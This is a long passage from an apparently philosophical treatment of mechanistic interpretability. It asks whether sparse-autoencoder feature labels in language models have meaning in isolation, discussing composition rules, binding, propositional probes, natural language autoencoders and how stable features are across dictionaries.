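The error disappears under a composition rule in which "good" adds 2 and "not" changes that to −1.5. Each feature can keep a short label, as long as the description also includes the rule for combining them. The rule matters even more for "not", which contributes 0 without "good" and −3.5 with it, so an average would not show what it does. "Reverses the sentiment of what follows" is a far better label. It is still an isolated label, since it mentions no particular feature, but it describes a function, as the definition of "every" does.

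Without the rule, adding up contributions can also count the same effect twice. The score for "not good" is −1.5. Ablating "good" raises the score to 0, so "good" contributes −1.5. Ablating "not" instead raises it to 2, so "not" contributes −3.5. The two contributions add up to −5, which is more than three times the actual score.

A real network behaves in a similar way. In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) studied an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time and updates a running state. They first trained networks on a toy language in which "good" counts +1, "extremely" doubles the next word, and "not" reverses the sign of the next four. Words like "good" pushed the state along a line that represented the sentiment so far. "Not" pushed it off the line for four steps, which changed the effect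 of the words that followed.

They then examined a network trained on Yelp reviews. Shuffling the words of the reviews lowered its accuracy by only about 4%, to nearly the level of a simple model that gives each word a fixed value and adds up the values. So one value per word was enough for most reviews. Adding a few rules for words like "not" and "extremely" to the simple model recovered more than 90% of the network's advantage over it.

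This result is encouraging for anyone who wants to keep short labels and add rules to them. But it concerns words, which have known boundaries, and a network with only one task. A language model has to predict every kind of text, and it may need far more rules than anyone could write down.

### Activations that no text produces

Swapping is the weakest part of the transfer from words to features. When a swap produces "Alex is probable to leave", English speakers notice the error, and Hodges's definition treats it as a difference between the two words. A language model computes an output from any list of numbers, including lists that no text would produce, with no sign that a swap has failed.

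Ablation can easily produce such a list. Grindrod found four features active on "growing" in *Moby-Dick*. Removing the one for forms of "grow" leaves an unspecified verb ending in "-ing", probably to do with the body. The model may never have processed anything like this in training. If so, the difference in output would include the model's response to an unfamiliar input as well as the feature's normal contribution.

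Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how readily this happens. Suppose that the normal activations for some class of texts fill a disc of radius 1. The points $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, measured from its centre, both lie on the edge. Take the first coordinate from one and the second from the other, and the result is $(1, 1)$, which is $\sqrt{2}$ from the centre and so outside the disc. The researchers also tested three common methods on real models, and all three produced activations that differed from the normal ones. One of the methods was replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, so the problem can arise before anyone ablates a feature. (Subtracting $c_i d_i$ from the original activation, as in the formula above, avoids that part of it.)

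Some of these departures are harmless. If the next layer multiplies the activation $h$ by a matrix $W$, and the change $v$ satisfies $Wv = 0$, then $W(h + v) = Wh$ and the layer's result doesn't change. Other departures activate pathways that the model doesn't normally use. Grant and colleagues built small examples in which such a pathway produced the behaviour the experimenter expected, but for the wrong reason. An ablation could therefore seem to confirm a label without showing what the feature does in ordinary texts.

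One response is to check how unusual each altered activation is. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score answers during training, measures its distance from the mean $\mu$ of normal activations as

$$D = \sqrt{(a - \mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(a - \mu)},$$

where $a$ is the altered activation and $\Sigma$ records how normal activations vary together. By default the library flags anything with $D$ above 2. It then treats a flagged change as harmless if its effect is less than a tenth of the original difference in output, and as suspect otherwise.

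Neither threshold is safe to apply mechanically. If normal activations follow a bell curve in $d$ dimensions, a typical one is about $\sqrt{d}$ from the mean on this measure, so with 100 dimensions a distance of 10 is typical. A large effect may also be genuine, since an important feature should have one.

Another response is to use only activations that real texts produce. To find what "good" contributes, one can compare the score for "a good film" with the score for "a film", and the score for "not a good film" with that for "not a film". This is closer to what Hodges's definition requires, because every phrase in the comparison is something people might write. But changing a word usually changes several features at once, so the comparison measures the contribution of the word and not of any one feature.

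## Whether anything in a language model plays the part of a sentence

Comparing "a good film" with "a film" shows how "good" changes a model's score for the phrase. But the context principle is about sentences, and it isn't obvious that anything inside a language model is enough like a sentence for the principle to apply to features.

Anything in a language model that plays the part of a sentence would have to meet two conditions. Features would have to be parts of it, since otherwise the principle would have no bearing on their labels, and there would have to be some reason to think that its meaning comes before theirs. Frege started from sentences because he could say when they are true without picturing what their words stand for. Dummett started from them because a sentence is the smallest unit with which a speaker can assert, ask or command. The candidates in a language model are the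 sentence in its input, the activation at one token, the whole computation up to the output, and a claim that someone attributes to the model, such as that Alice lives in Paris.

### The sentence in the input

Frege's and Dummett's reasons for the context principle apply to an ordinary sentence such as "Pass the salt". But the parts of that sentence are words such as "salt", not features such as feature 560, so features could contribute to its meaning only if the model computed such a meaning.

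Grindrod (2026), in *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy*, assumes that language models interpret text, and asks what theory of meaning the transformer implements. The transformer is the design behind all the leading language models. It starts with a fixed vector for each word in its vocabulary, called a token embedding. A step called self-attention then gives each word a new vector that takes account of the words around it. From the current vector of each word $i$, the model computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The new vector is a weighted sum of the values,

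$$x_i' = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{\langle q_i, k_j\rangle}}{\sum_l e^{\langle q_i, k_l\rangle}},$$

in which word $j$ counts for more if its key matches the query of word $i$. (Real models also rescale the inner products.) In "punk rock", a large weight on "punk" could move the vector for "rock" towards music. The model does this many times over in each layer, and training alone decides what each of these steps responds to.

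The result is a vector for each word and none for the sentence. Grindrod points out that all the vectors in a sentence, taken together, contain too much to be its meaning. The vectors for "Birds fly" change if the text before it is "London is the capital of England", although the sentence means the same either way. He thinks a notion of sentence meaning is probably latent in the vectors, because chatbots can explain what a sentence means, but nobody yet knows what form it takes.

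In models that generate text, such as Gemma, attention also runs only from later words back to earlier ones. The activation on "dog" is therefore the same in "The dog bites the man" as in "The dog wants its dinner". The features active on "dog" can depend on anything earlier in the text, including previous sentences, but not on the words that follow, so the context that affects a feature is not the sentence it appears in.

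### Word meaning before any context

Token embeddings can be used to test something like the literal reading of Frege's principle. If words had no meaning outside sentences, the embeddings might be placeholders, with attention supplying all the meaning later. The corresponding view about people, meaning eliminativism, holds that speakers store no meanings for words and rely on memories of past uses and general knowledge.

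*Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (Grindrod and Grindrod, 2025) sorted the embeddings of all 50,265 tokens in RoBERTa-base into 200 clusters of nearby vectors. It set aside 74 clusters that consisted of word fragments and symbols or were devoted to a few specific words. Another 67 had a clear common meaning, such as clothing, body parts, time zones or Halloween figures.

Judging clusters by eye is subjective, so the study also used people's ratings of words for five qualities, including how pleasant and how concrete each word is. One cluster contained "horrible", "disgusting" and 338 other words rated for pleasantness. About 79% of these words fell into the lowest three of eight pleasantness bands, compared with 18% of all rated words in the vocabulary. None of 100,000 random samples of the same size was nearly as unusual. Seventy-three clusters differed from chance on at least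 one quality, though a few of these results rest on very few rated words.

If these vectors count as meanings, the literal reading is false of the words in RoBERTa. The metasemantic reading still holds, because the model learned its embeddings from how words are used in sentences. A word's stored meaning can also be quite different from its meaning in use. In BERT, a similar model, the nearest neighbours of "rock" include "stone", "boulder" and "cliff" but also "pop" and "punk". Attention changes every embedding that passes through it, and Grindrod concludes that the stored meaning almost never reaches the final interpretation unchanged.

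None of this shows that features have meanings before any context. Researchers usually look for features in later layers, where attention has already changed the vectors.

### The activation at one token

An activation does have features as its parts, since a sparse autoencoder writes it as a weighted sum of them. This makes it the natural counterpart of the sentence for anyone who labels features. Unfortunately, a sum has no order:

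$$a_{\text{dog}} + a_{\text{bites}} + a_{\text{man}} = a_{\text{man}} + a_{\text{bites}} + a_{\text{dog}}.$$

"Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have the same three labels, "dog", "bites" and "man". If the activation at the end of the sentence were just the sum of these three features, the model couldn't use it to work out who bit whom. Keeping track of which things go together is called the binding problem. Listing the labels in word order wouldn't solve it, because "the man was bitten by the dog" mentions the man first but describes the same event as "dog bites man".

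*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) defines a measure of what such a list leaves out. Let $F$ be the features present in a scene, $O$ the way they are grouped into objects, and $Z$ the representation. The conditional binding information is

$$I(O; Z \mid F) = H(O \mid F) - H(O \mid Z, F),$$

where $H$ is uncertainty in bits. Suppose a text is equally likely to describe a green square and a blue circle, or a blue square and a green circle. Knowing which colours and shapes occur leaves one bit of uncertainty. A representation that settles the matter carries one bit of binding information, and a bare list of colours and shapes carries none.

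A dictionary could avoid the problem with a separate feature for each combination, but with 1,000 nouns and 500 verbs, it would need 500 million features to cover sentences like "dog bites man". It would need far fewer features like "dog, as the one acting", only two for each noun. But if a text described two events, these features would not show which actor did which thing.

### How models bind things together

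Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied short texts that place one person, Alice, in the capital of France and another, Bob, in the capital of Thailand. They proposed that the model adds a marker, which they call a binding ID, to the activations of each name and its country. For a country $a$ in the $k$-th pair, the activation is

$$f(a) + b(k),$$

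where $f(a)$ depends on the country and $b(k)$ only on the pair. The same goes for names, with markers of their own.

To test this, they estimated the difference between the markers for the two pairs by averaging over many texts, which let them switch the markers on the two countries without changing the countries themselves. If the proposal is right, the model should then place Alice in Bangkok. The table shows how often LLaMA-30B still gave the answer that fitted the original text.

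| Markers switched | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| On the countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| On the names | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| On both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Adding random vectors instead made almost no difference. The last row is the most informative, because switching both sets of markers makes them match again and restores the right answers. A marker therefore works only by matching or failing to match a marker on another token, and unlike a feature for salt, it has no subject matter of its own. The texts that activate it would mention an assortment of people and countries. "Belongs to the first pair" would be a fair label, but useful only with a composition rule that things with matching markers go together.

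Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model of two families, but also a question-answering task in which a model used another method. Later work has complicated the picture further. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, looked at the last token of a question, where the model prepares its answer. One of their texts has this form:

- Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?

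Into the run on this text they copied the last token's activation from a run on another:

- Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

If the copied activation points to the second pair, the model should answer "jam". If it points to whatever Ann loves, the answer should be "ale", and if it points straight to the word "pie", the answer should be "pie". All three effects occurred across nine models. When the text contained 20 groups of items, position largely determined the answer near the beginning and end of the list, but in the middle it accounted for only about 20% of the behaviour of a small Gemma model. A combination of the three mechanisms reproduced the models' predictions with 95% agreement.

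So an activation taken from a text in which Ann loves pie can produce "jam" or "ale" when put into another text. It acts partly as an instruction for finding something elsewhere, which makes it more like a word than a sentence. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) gives another reason not to treat a single activation as the equivalent of a sentence. It tested Llama-3.1-70B on texts in which objects are put into boxes and moved around. Probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations, did not find a consistent record of what was in all the boxes in the model's activation at the final token.

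### The whole run

A run is everything the model computes on a text, up to and including the probabilities it gives to each possible next token. It includes the features at every layer and token, so it leaves out no binding information. Dummett's argument seems to fit runs well, because a model affects anyone outside it only through its output, just as a speaker affects others only by saying something. On this view a feature has meaning only through its effect on the output, which is also what ablation measures.

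But each run produces only one token. The output "the" is not an assertion, a question or a command. Writing "Paris is in France", with its full stop, takes about five runs, so a single run produces less than Dummett's smallest unit. Next-token probabilities can be better or worse, but not true or false. Giving 0.9 to the word that comes next is better than giving it 0.1. This standard of success is enough to define a contribution, but it doesn't give a run truth conditions, which Frege relied on.

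The context of a run is also much larger than a sentence, and may be a conversation of thousands of words. It is reasonable to ask for a feature's meaning only in that context, but researchers already do this when they ablate features or trace their effects through a run. This is no reason to think that the label for salt is false.

### A claim attributed to the model

The claim that Alice lives in Paris can be true or false, so it is the kind of whole Frege had in mind. Chalmers (2025) argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that understanding an AI system requires attributing such claims to it. He distinguishes conceptual interpretability, which identifies the concepts a system is using, from propositional interpretability, which identifies what the system takes to be true or is trying to bring about.

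His clearest example is a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active. It could be representing *Kill humans* or *Don't kill humans*, and a list of active concepts may not show which. A label for "don't" would help, but not if the text also told the system not to do something else. Even knowing the full claim, such as that a certain group is often refused loans, isn't enough to tell whether the system believes it or aims at it. Philosophers call beliefs, desires and the like propositional attitudes, because they are attitudes to a claim.

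Chalmers sets researchers the long-term goal of "thought logging", which means keeping a record of a system's most relevant attitudes over time. A log for a chess program might list the goal of winning, a judgement with probability 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move. He compares four existing methods with this ideal:

| Method | What it offers | Main shortcomings |
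|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing, which restores activations in a disrupted run to find the ones that matter | Finds where a model stores a fact, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and lets researchers change it to Rome | Works on one fact at a time, and the edited model still doesn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower" |
| Probes | Can decode whole claims, such as that there is a black tile on e4 in the board game Othello | Researchers must choose the claims beforehand and know when they are true |
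| Sparse autoencoders | Produce a list of active features without anyone choosing them beforehand | Mostly find concepts, and don't show how these combine into claims |
| Chains of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning | Come as whole sentences, sometimes with goals and probabilities | Are often inaccurate and leave things out |

He accepts that some features may stand for whole claims, such as the claim that a piece of code is unsafe, but thinks it impossible for every claim to have its own feature. The alternative is to find out how concepts combine, which Williams and colleagues also list as an open question in interpretability.

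Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, did this for a small world of names, countries, occupations and foods. They trained one probe for each of these categories, then paired every country, occupation and food with a name by comparing binding markers. The comparison between two activations $Z_s$ and $Z_t$ has the form

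$$Z_s^{\top} H Z_t,$$

where the matrix $H$ makes the result large when the markers match. To find $H$, they moved the markers for two pairs to their midpoint, which left the model guessing between two countries, and measured which small changes restored the right answer.

They trained the probes on simple sentences about two people, then tested them on short stories and on Spanish translations of those stories. The score was the number of claims found in both the text and the probes' output, divided by the number found in either. The probes' score came within 10% of the score from prompting the model for the claims. When a hidden instruction or a gender bias led the model to answer wrongly, the probes still tended to recover the claims in the text.

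This is an advance on a list of labels, but it would not distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". In their small world, a country can only be where someone lives and a food can only be what someone likes, so the probes don't need to distinguish roles. But a dog and a man can each bite, so markers that put "dog", "bites" and "man" into one group would not show which one does. Feng and colleagues leave the binding of things to roles for future work.

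Their method also builds claims out of parts, which raises the question of whether the parts come first. Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *From Frege to ChatGPT*, describe a test for this from the philosopher Gareth Evans. In a language with 10 names and 10 predicates, and so 100 sentences, a speaker might know what each of the 20 words means, or might have learned 100 separate sentence meanings. The test is to teach the speaker a new name in one sentence and see whether they understand it in sentences with the other predicates.

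Feng and Steinhardt ran an experiment a little like this. They replaced the activation for Alice's country with one for another country from an unrelated text, and the model then answered as if Alice lived there. The model seems to work with parts that it can recombine, which is evidence of compositionality. But compositionality is compatible with the context principle on most readings, and the experiment doesn't show whether the parts or the claims have their meaning first. The methodological reading also fits how Feng and colleagues made their probes, since they found the direction for each country by averaging activations from whole texts that mention it.

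### Sentences in place of labels

Another way to put the whole first is to describe an entire activation in sentences instead of labelling its parts. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained a language model to take activations from another model, singly or in sequence, and answer questions about them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, generated descriptions without needing questions. They point out that a sparse autoencoder can describe an activation only as "a weighted sum of atoms from a fixed vocabulary". English sentences are not limited in this way and can express, for example, that the dog bit the man.

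Their method uses two copies of the model under study. One turns an activation $h$ into a short English description, and the other turns the description back into an activation $\hat h$. After a first stage in which both learn from summaries of the preceding text, training rewards descriptions from which the second copy can rebuild $h$ accurately. With $\bar h$ as the average activation, the score is

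$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2},$$

which is 0 for always guessing the average and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. On three Claude models it reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions are related to the model's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the descriptions suggested that it would end with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse and the carrots to cheese, converted the original and edited versions into activations, and steered the model with the difference between the two. This worked about half the time, and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house".

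But the descriptions often contain false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that does not appear in the text. Statements about the general theme were more often true than statements about details. Statements were also more often true when they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the score itself is the problem, because a description only has to identify an activation to rebuild it, as "the house opposite the church" identifies a house without describing what happens inside. They accept that steering with edited descriptions shows some causal connection, but not that the model had the belief or plan described. This seems right about the score, but it is less damaging to findings that the researchers confirmed in other ways,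 as when descriptions of Claude's unexpected replies in Russian led them to faulty training data. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests descriptions of Qwen3-8B's activations against known facts, such as the native language of the person who wrote an English essay. Such a test can show that a description is true, but not what the model uses the information for.

Training rewards the description as a whole and never tests its sentences individually. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single statements, deleting a true one harmed the reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify which statements were false. A high score for a whole description therefore doesn't show which of its sentences are true, much as the meaning of "María no fuma" doesn't determine what "no" means.

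## Whether the same features turn up whenever one looks

A feature label describes one column of one sparse autoencoder's decoder matrix. Training another autoencoder on the same model produces another matrix, and the old labels carry over only if roughly the same features appear in it, which many don't. If what a feature responds to depends on the other features learned with it, a label for that feature alone may name something that the next autoencoder won't contain.

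Researchers disagree about how serious this is. Some treat a dictionary as one useful way among many to divide up a model's activations. Others think the most common features belong to the model itself and will turn up in any dictionary that is large enough and well trained.

### How one feature depends on its neighbours

The dependence comes from the penalty on feature activity. Suppose that when a model reads the word "short", its activation is the sum of a direction $a_S$, for beginning with the letter S, and a direction $a_w$, for the word itself. Both directions have length 1 and they are at right angles. An autoencoder can then rebuild the activation exactly in two ways:

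$$h = 1\cdot a_S + 1\cdot a_w = \sqrt2\cdot\frac{a_S + a_w}{\sqrt2}.$$

Two features at strength 1 incur a penalty of $2\alpha$. For a single feature at strength $\sqrt2$, whose direction combines the other two, the penalty is only about $1.41\alpha$, so training favours it. Many newer autoencoders, known as TopK, have no such penalty but allow only a fixed number of active features per token. In those, combining two directions leaves room for another feature.

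A larger dictionary may split a general feature into several narrow ones. A small dictionary might have a feature for punctuation marks, while a larger one has features for full stops, question marks and commas but none for punctuation. The direction of each narrower feature now includes the direction for punctuation. The label "commas" is true, but no label in the larger dictionary covers the general category, which the model may well use.

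Absorption leaves the general feature in place but with gaps. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, found an example in a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 features, one was active on "she", "her" and "girl", and on names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding feature was not active on "Lily", which had its own feature. A feature for women's names can in this way come to exclude "Lily", which makes the label "women's names" false. The label "Lily" is incomplete for the new feature, which also carries the information that Lily is female.

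Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named the problem and traced one case in detail. In a dictionary for Gemma-2-2b, feature 6510 is active on most tokens that begin with S, but on "short" a feature for that word, 1085, is active instead. The direction of feature 1085 has only about a fifth as much in common with the direction for S as that of feature 6510 does, but it was about five times as active, so it supplied a similar amount of information about the first letter. When the researchers asked the model for the first letter of "short", ablating feature 1085 had by far the largest effect. After they removed the S component from the feature's direction, ablating it made little difference.

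Chanin and colleagues also reproduced absorption in a toy setting with four planted features in 50 dimensions. An autoencoder recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only together with another, absorption appeared, although the problem was otherwise no harder. The researchers then found absorption in all of the hundreds of dictionaries they tested.

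Merging combines into one feature things that a model may represent separately. With three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary can have six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, and describe a blue square with two of them. A larger dictionary can have nine features, one for each combination, and describe it with one. The label "blue square" would then be accurate, but it would suggest that the model represents blue squares as a single thing, when it may only use the colour and the shape separately.

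Absorption resembles Saussure's example of "sheep" and "mutton", because what one item covers depends on what else is in the vocabulary. None of these researchers mentions Saussure. The dependence is closer to holism than to Frege's principle, and a label can still be true without mentioning other features. "Women's names except Lily" would be correct, for example, though one needs to know about the Lily feature to understand the exception.

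### Dictionaries of different sizes

Some researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would be the definitive one. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested this on the language models GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2b. They call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no feature breaks down into simpler ones).

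One test for completeness added single features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the feature carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it got worse, the same information was now counted twice, and the new feature had to replace an old one instead. For GPT-2, 657 of the 1,536 features in one dictionary had no close counterpart in a dictionary half the size. One was active on the phrase "make sure", and the smaller dictionary was much worse at reconstructing activations where that phrase occurred.

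"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" describes a test of whether features are atomic, in which a second autoencoder was trained on the 49,152 directions in a large GPT-2 dictionary to see whether they were sums of a few others. The second autoencoder split the feature for Albert Einstein into scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of such parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing.

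Leask and colleagues make a convincing case against completeness for the small dictionaries they tested. Their case against atomicity is weaker, because the second autoencoder accounted for only about 55% of the variation in the directions. The decomposition of the Einstein feature also includes beginning with E, which isn't part of who Einstein was. The feature may carry that information only because of absorption, in which case the decomposition would reflect the dictionary more than the model's idea of Einstein. The label "Albert Einstein" would still be true of the texts that activate the feature. Leask and colleagues leave open whether canonical features exist, and advise researchers to choose a dictionary size that suits the task.

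While Grindrod counts the growth of dictionaries against the view that features are ingredients of meaning, Bussmann and colleagues treat splitting, absorption and merging as faults in the training method, which their Matryoshka autoencoders are meant to repair. The one they trained on Gemma-2-2b had 65,536 features in order, and its score added up five reconstruction errors:

$$\sum_{m}\,\lVert h - \hat h_m\rVert_2^2, \qquad m = 2048,\ 6144,\ 14336,\ 30720,\ 65536.$$

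Here $\hat h_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features alone. Suppose the feature for women's names is among the first 2,048 and the Lily feature comes later. If the general feature did not fire on "Lily", the smallest group would reconstruct that activation badly, and the score would be worse. The general feature therefore has to fire on "Lily" too.

With an average of 40 features active per token, the nested autoencoder had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a similar autoencoder without nesting. Identifying a word's first letter took one of its features, compared with three from the other autoencoder. But its reconstruction explained 70% of the variation in the activations rather than 72%, and training took about 50% longer. Automatic labels scored about equally well for both autoencoders, which suggests that label scores are a poor guide to absorption.

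*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) builds the hierarchy into the autoencoder itself. Each general feature has a small autoencoder that runs only when that feature is active. The direction for "corgi" is then the direction for "dog" plus a direction for what distinguishes corgis from other dogs. In the paper's dictionary, a feature for marriage had narrower features below it for divorce, engagement and marriage. An isolated label fits these narrower features poorly, because "corgi" describes the sum of the two directions and the second direction has meaning only as a difference among dogs.

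### Changing only the random seed

Nesting does not guarantee that two runs will produce the same features, as *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out. Training starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the seed. They paired the features of two dictionaries one to one to maximise the average cosine. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder row and matching by decoder column gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time. That allows an angle of about 46 degrees, which is still much closer than chance, because random directions in such large spaces are nearly always close to perpendicular.

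Two runs on Pythia-160M, a small language model, shared 42% of their 32,768 features. Two runs on the larger Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 features, shared 30%. Even after nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the others.

Features with high-scoring labels did not always turn up again. One feature's label, "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", scored 0.865 out of 1. Its nearest match in the other dictionary had a label about characters inside longer, often non-English words, and the cosine similarity between the two features was 0.10. On average, though, features that recurred in more runs had better labels. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is "a pragmatically useful decomposition" and not a list of the features a model truly uses.

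Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Position*. They trained TopK autoencoders on a language model's activations and reached an average cosine of 0.80 between paired features from different runs. This conflicts less with the earlier result than it seems to, because the two use different measures. If half the pairs matched perfectly and the other half had a cosine of 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but only half the features would pass the 0.7 threshold.

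Song and colleagues also use a theorem to explain why runs should agree even though a dictionary has more features than the activation has numbers. Suppose two dictionaries of $m$ features both rebuild a suitable set of examples exactly, and in each dictionary no two different lists of at most $k$ feature strengths produce the same activation. The two dictionaries must then be the same apart from order and scale. But the theorem requires $k\binom{m}{k}^2$ examples, which is 940,800 for 16 features with three active at a time. Real dictionaries, with thousands of features and dozens active, would need far more examples than any training set contains, and they never rebuild activations exactly. The theorem may require more than is necessary, since TopK autoencoders in a toy problem with 16 features recovered the planted directions with an average cosine of 0.97 from 50,000 examples.

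In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2 and checked how many of the other 95 runs contained a match for each feature. About 52% of features were stable, recurring in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, recurring in at most 5%. The unstable features were active less than half as often as the stable ones. Removing them did little harm to the reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable features, compared with 11% of those for stable features.

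Although the unstable features differed from run to run, together they occupied much the same part of the activation space each time. This could happen if a model used a whole plane to represent, say, a set of related word fragments, and each autoencoder divided the plane along different directions. In the same way, two surveyors can measure the same flat field, one along north and east and the other along north-east and south-east. A label for one of the autoencoder's directions would then depend on an accident of training, unlike a description of the whole plane.

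More training data helps only up to a point. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries trained on small amounts of data with ones trained on 500 million tokens. Reconstruction was nearly as good with a tenth of the data or less, but the features needed more data to stabilise. For one kind of autoencoder on Gemma-2-2b, 2% of features closely matched the 500-million-token dictionary after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. Absorption did not improve steadily with more data. Gerasimov and colleagues trained on up to 10 billion tokens and found that the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8%.

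Ghosh and colleagues also proved that dictionaries trained on different amounts of data will converge on the same features if four conditions hold. One condition is that all the dictionaries with the best possible score have the same features, and more data can't make this true if it is false.

### A theory of atomic features

Peng and colleagues argue that dictionaries would vary in roughly these ways even if models did have a definite set of basic features. Their starting point is a postulate, that every activation is exactly $f(x) = Az(x)$, with at most $K$ of the $M$ features active and no negative strengths. They also require that for some constant $\gamma > 0$ and every list $v$ with at most $2K$ nonzero entries,

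$$\lVert Av\rVert_2 \ge \gamma\,\lVert v\rVert_2 .$$

This ensures that the activation determines the features. If two lists of $K$ strengths gave the same activation, their difference $v$ would have at most $2K$ nonzero entries and $Av$ would be zero, so $v$ would be zero.

By their first theorem, these features are then the only efficient ones. Any other dictionary that describes every activation exactly needs at least $K$ features for some activation. If it has fewer than $M$ features in total, it sometimes needs at least $2K$. A dictionary with the same $M$ and $K$ must be the same dictionary, up to the order of its features. By analogy, someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might invent the word "sidewalktree". The word saves space until they have to describe a tree on its own. They then need a second word, "nosidewalk", and are back to using two.

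The theorem depends on a richness condition. For any choice of $K$ features, the combinations of strengths that occur must not all lie in a finite number of smaller subspaces. With $K = 2$ and features for blue and for square, one can plot each text as a point whose coordinates are the strengths of the two features. The condition fails if all the points lie on a few lines through the origin.

Both of the earlier toy examples break this condition. If every blue square has blue and square at strength 1, all the points coincide, and a single merged direction describes them perfectly. If "short" never occurs without "begins with S", no text activates only the feature for "short" and some third feature. The uniqueness theorem therefore doesn't cover the cases that cause merging and absorption.

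Real autoencoders are also too small to contain every feature, and their reconstructions are only approximate. A second theorem, which Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle, deals with this. Let $p_i$ be the probability that feature $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these probabilities for all features beyond the $m$ most common. A dictionary of size $m$ that comes close enough to the best possible score will contain a close match for feature $i$ whenever

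$$p_i \ge C\,T(m),$$

where $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $m$ or $M$. Larger dictionaries should therefore keep the common features and add rarer ones. The theorem assumes that each feature is sometimes active without any given other, and that the autoencoder allows the right number of active features, which nobody knows in practice.

The guarantee covers few features. If the probability of the $i$-th most common feature is proportional to $1/i^2$, the number of guaranteed features grows as $\sqrt m$, where $m$ is the dictionary size. Ignoring the constant factor, that gives 64 features for a dictionary of 4,096 and 362 for one of 131,072. Peng and colleagues recovered far more in simulations.

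A third theorem covers hierarchies, such as a feature for pets that is always active when a feature for dogs or for cats is. With room for only one feature, an autoencoder learns roughly "pet". With room for two, it learns "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", so no feature covers all pets. With room for three, it can learn all of them separately. Splitting should therefore reverse as dictionaries grow. Even then, only the texts that activate each feature are certain, because for any $\lambda \ge 0$

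$$z_{\text{pet}}a_{\text{pet}} + z_{\text{dog}}a_{\text{dog}} = (z_{\text{pet}} + \lambda z_{\text{dog}})\,a_{\text{pet}} + z_{\text{dog}}\,(a_{\text{dog}} - \lambda a_{\text{pet}}).$$

Two decompositions can give the same activation from features that are active on the same texts, yet use different directions for dogs. A label based on those texts would still apply, but a prediction about what steering with the dog feature does might not hold.

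### Testing the theory

Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features on two large embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into a single vector, for uses such as search, rather than generating text.

About 70% of the features in dictionaries of 4,096 had a match in every larger dictionary, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Dictionaries trained on different data, such as texts with and without material from Wikipedia, shared between 26% and 59% of their features. Principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions in which data vary most, served as a comparison. At most 15% of its directions matched, and usually about 1%, so similarity between the datasets cannot explain most of the overlap.

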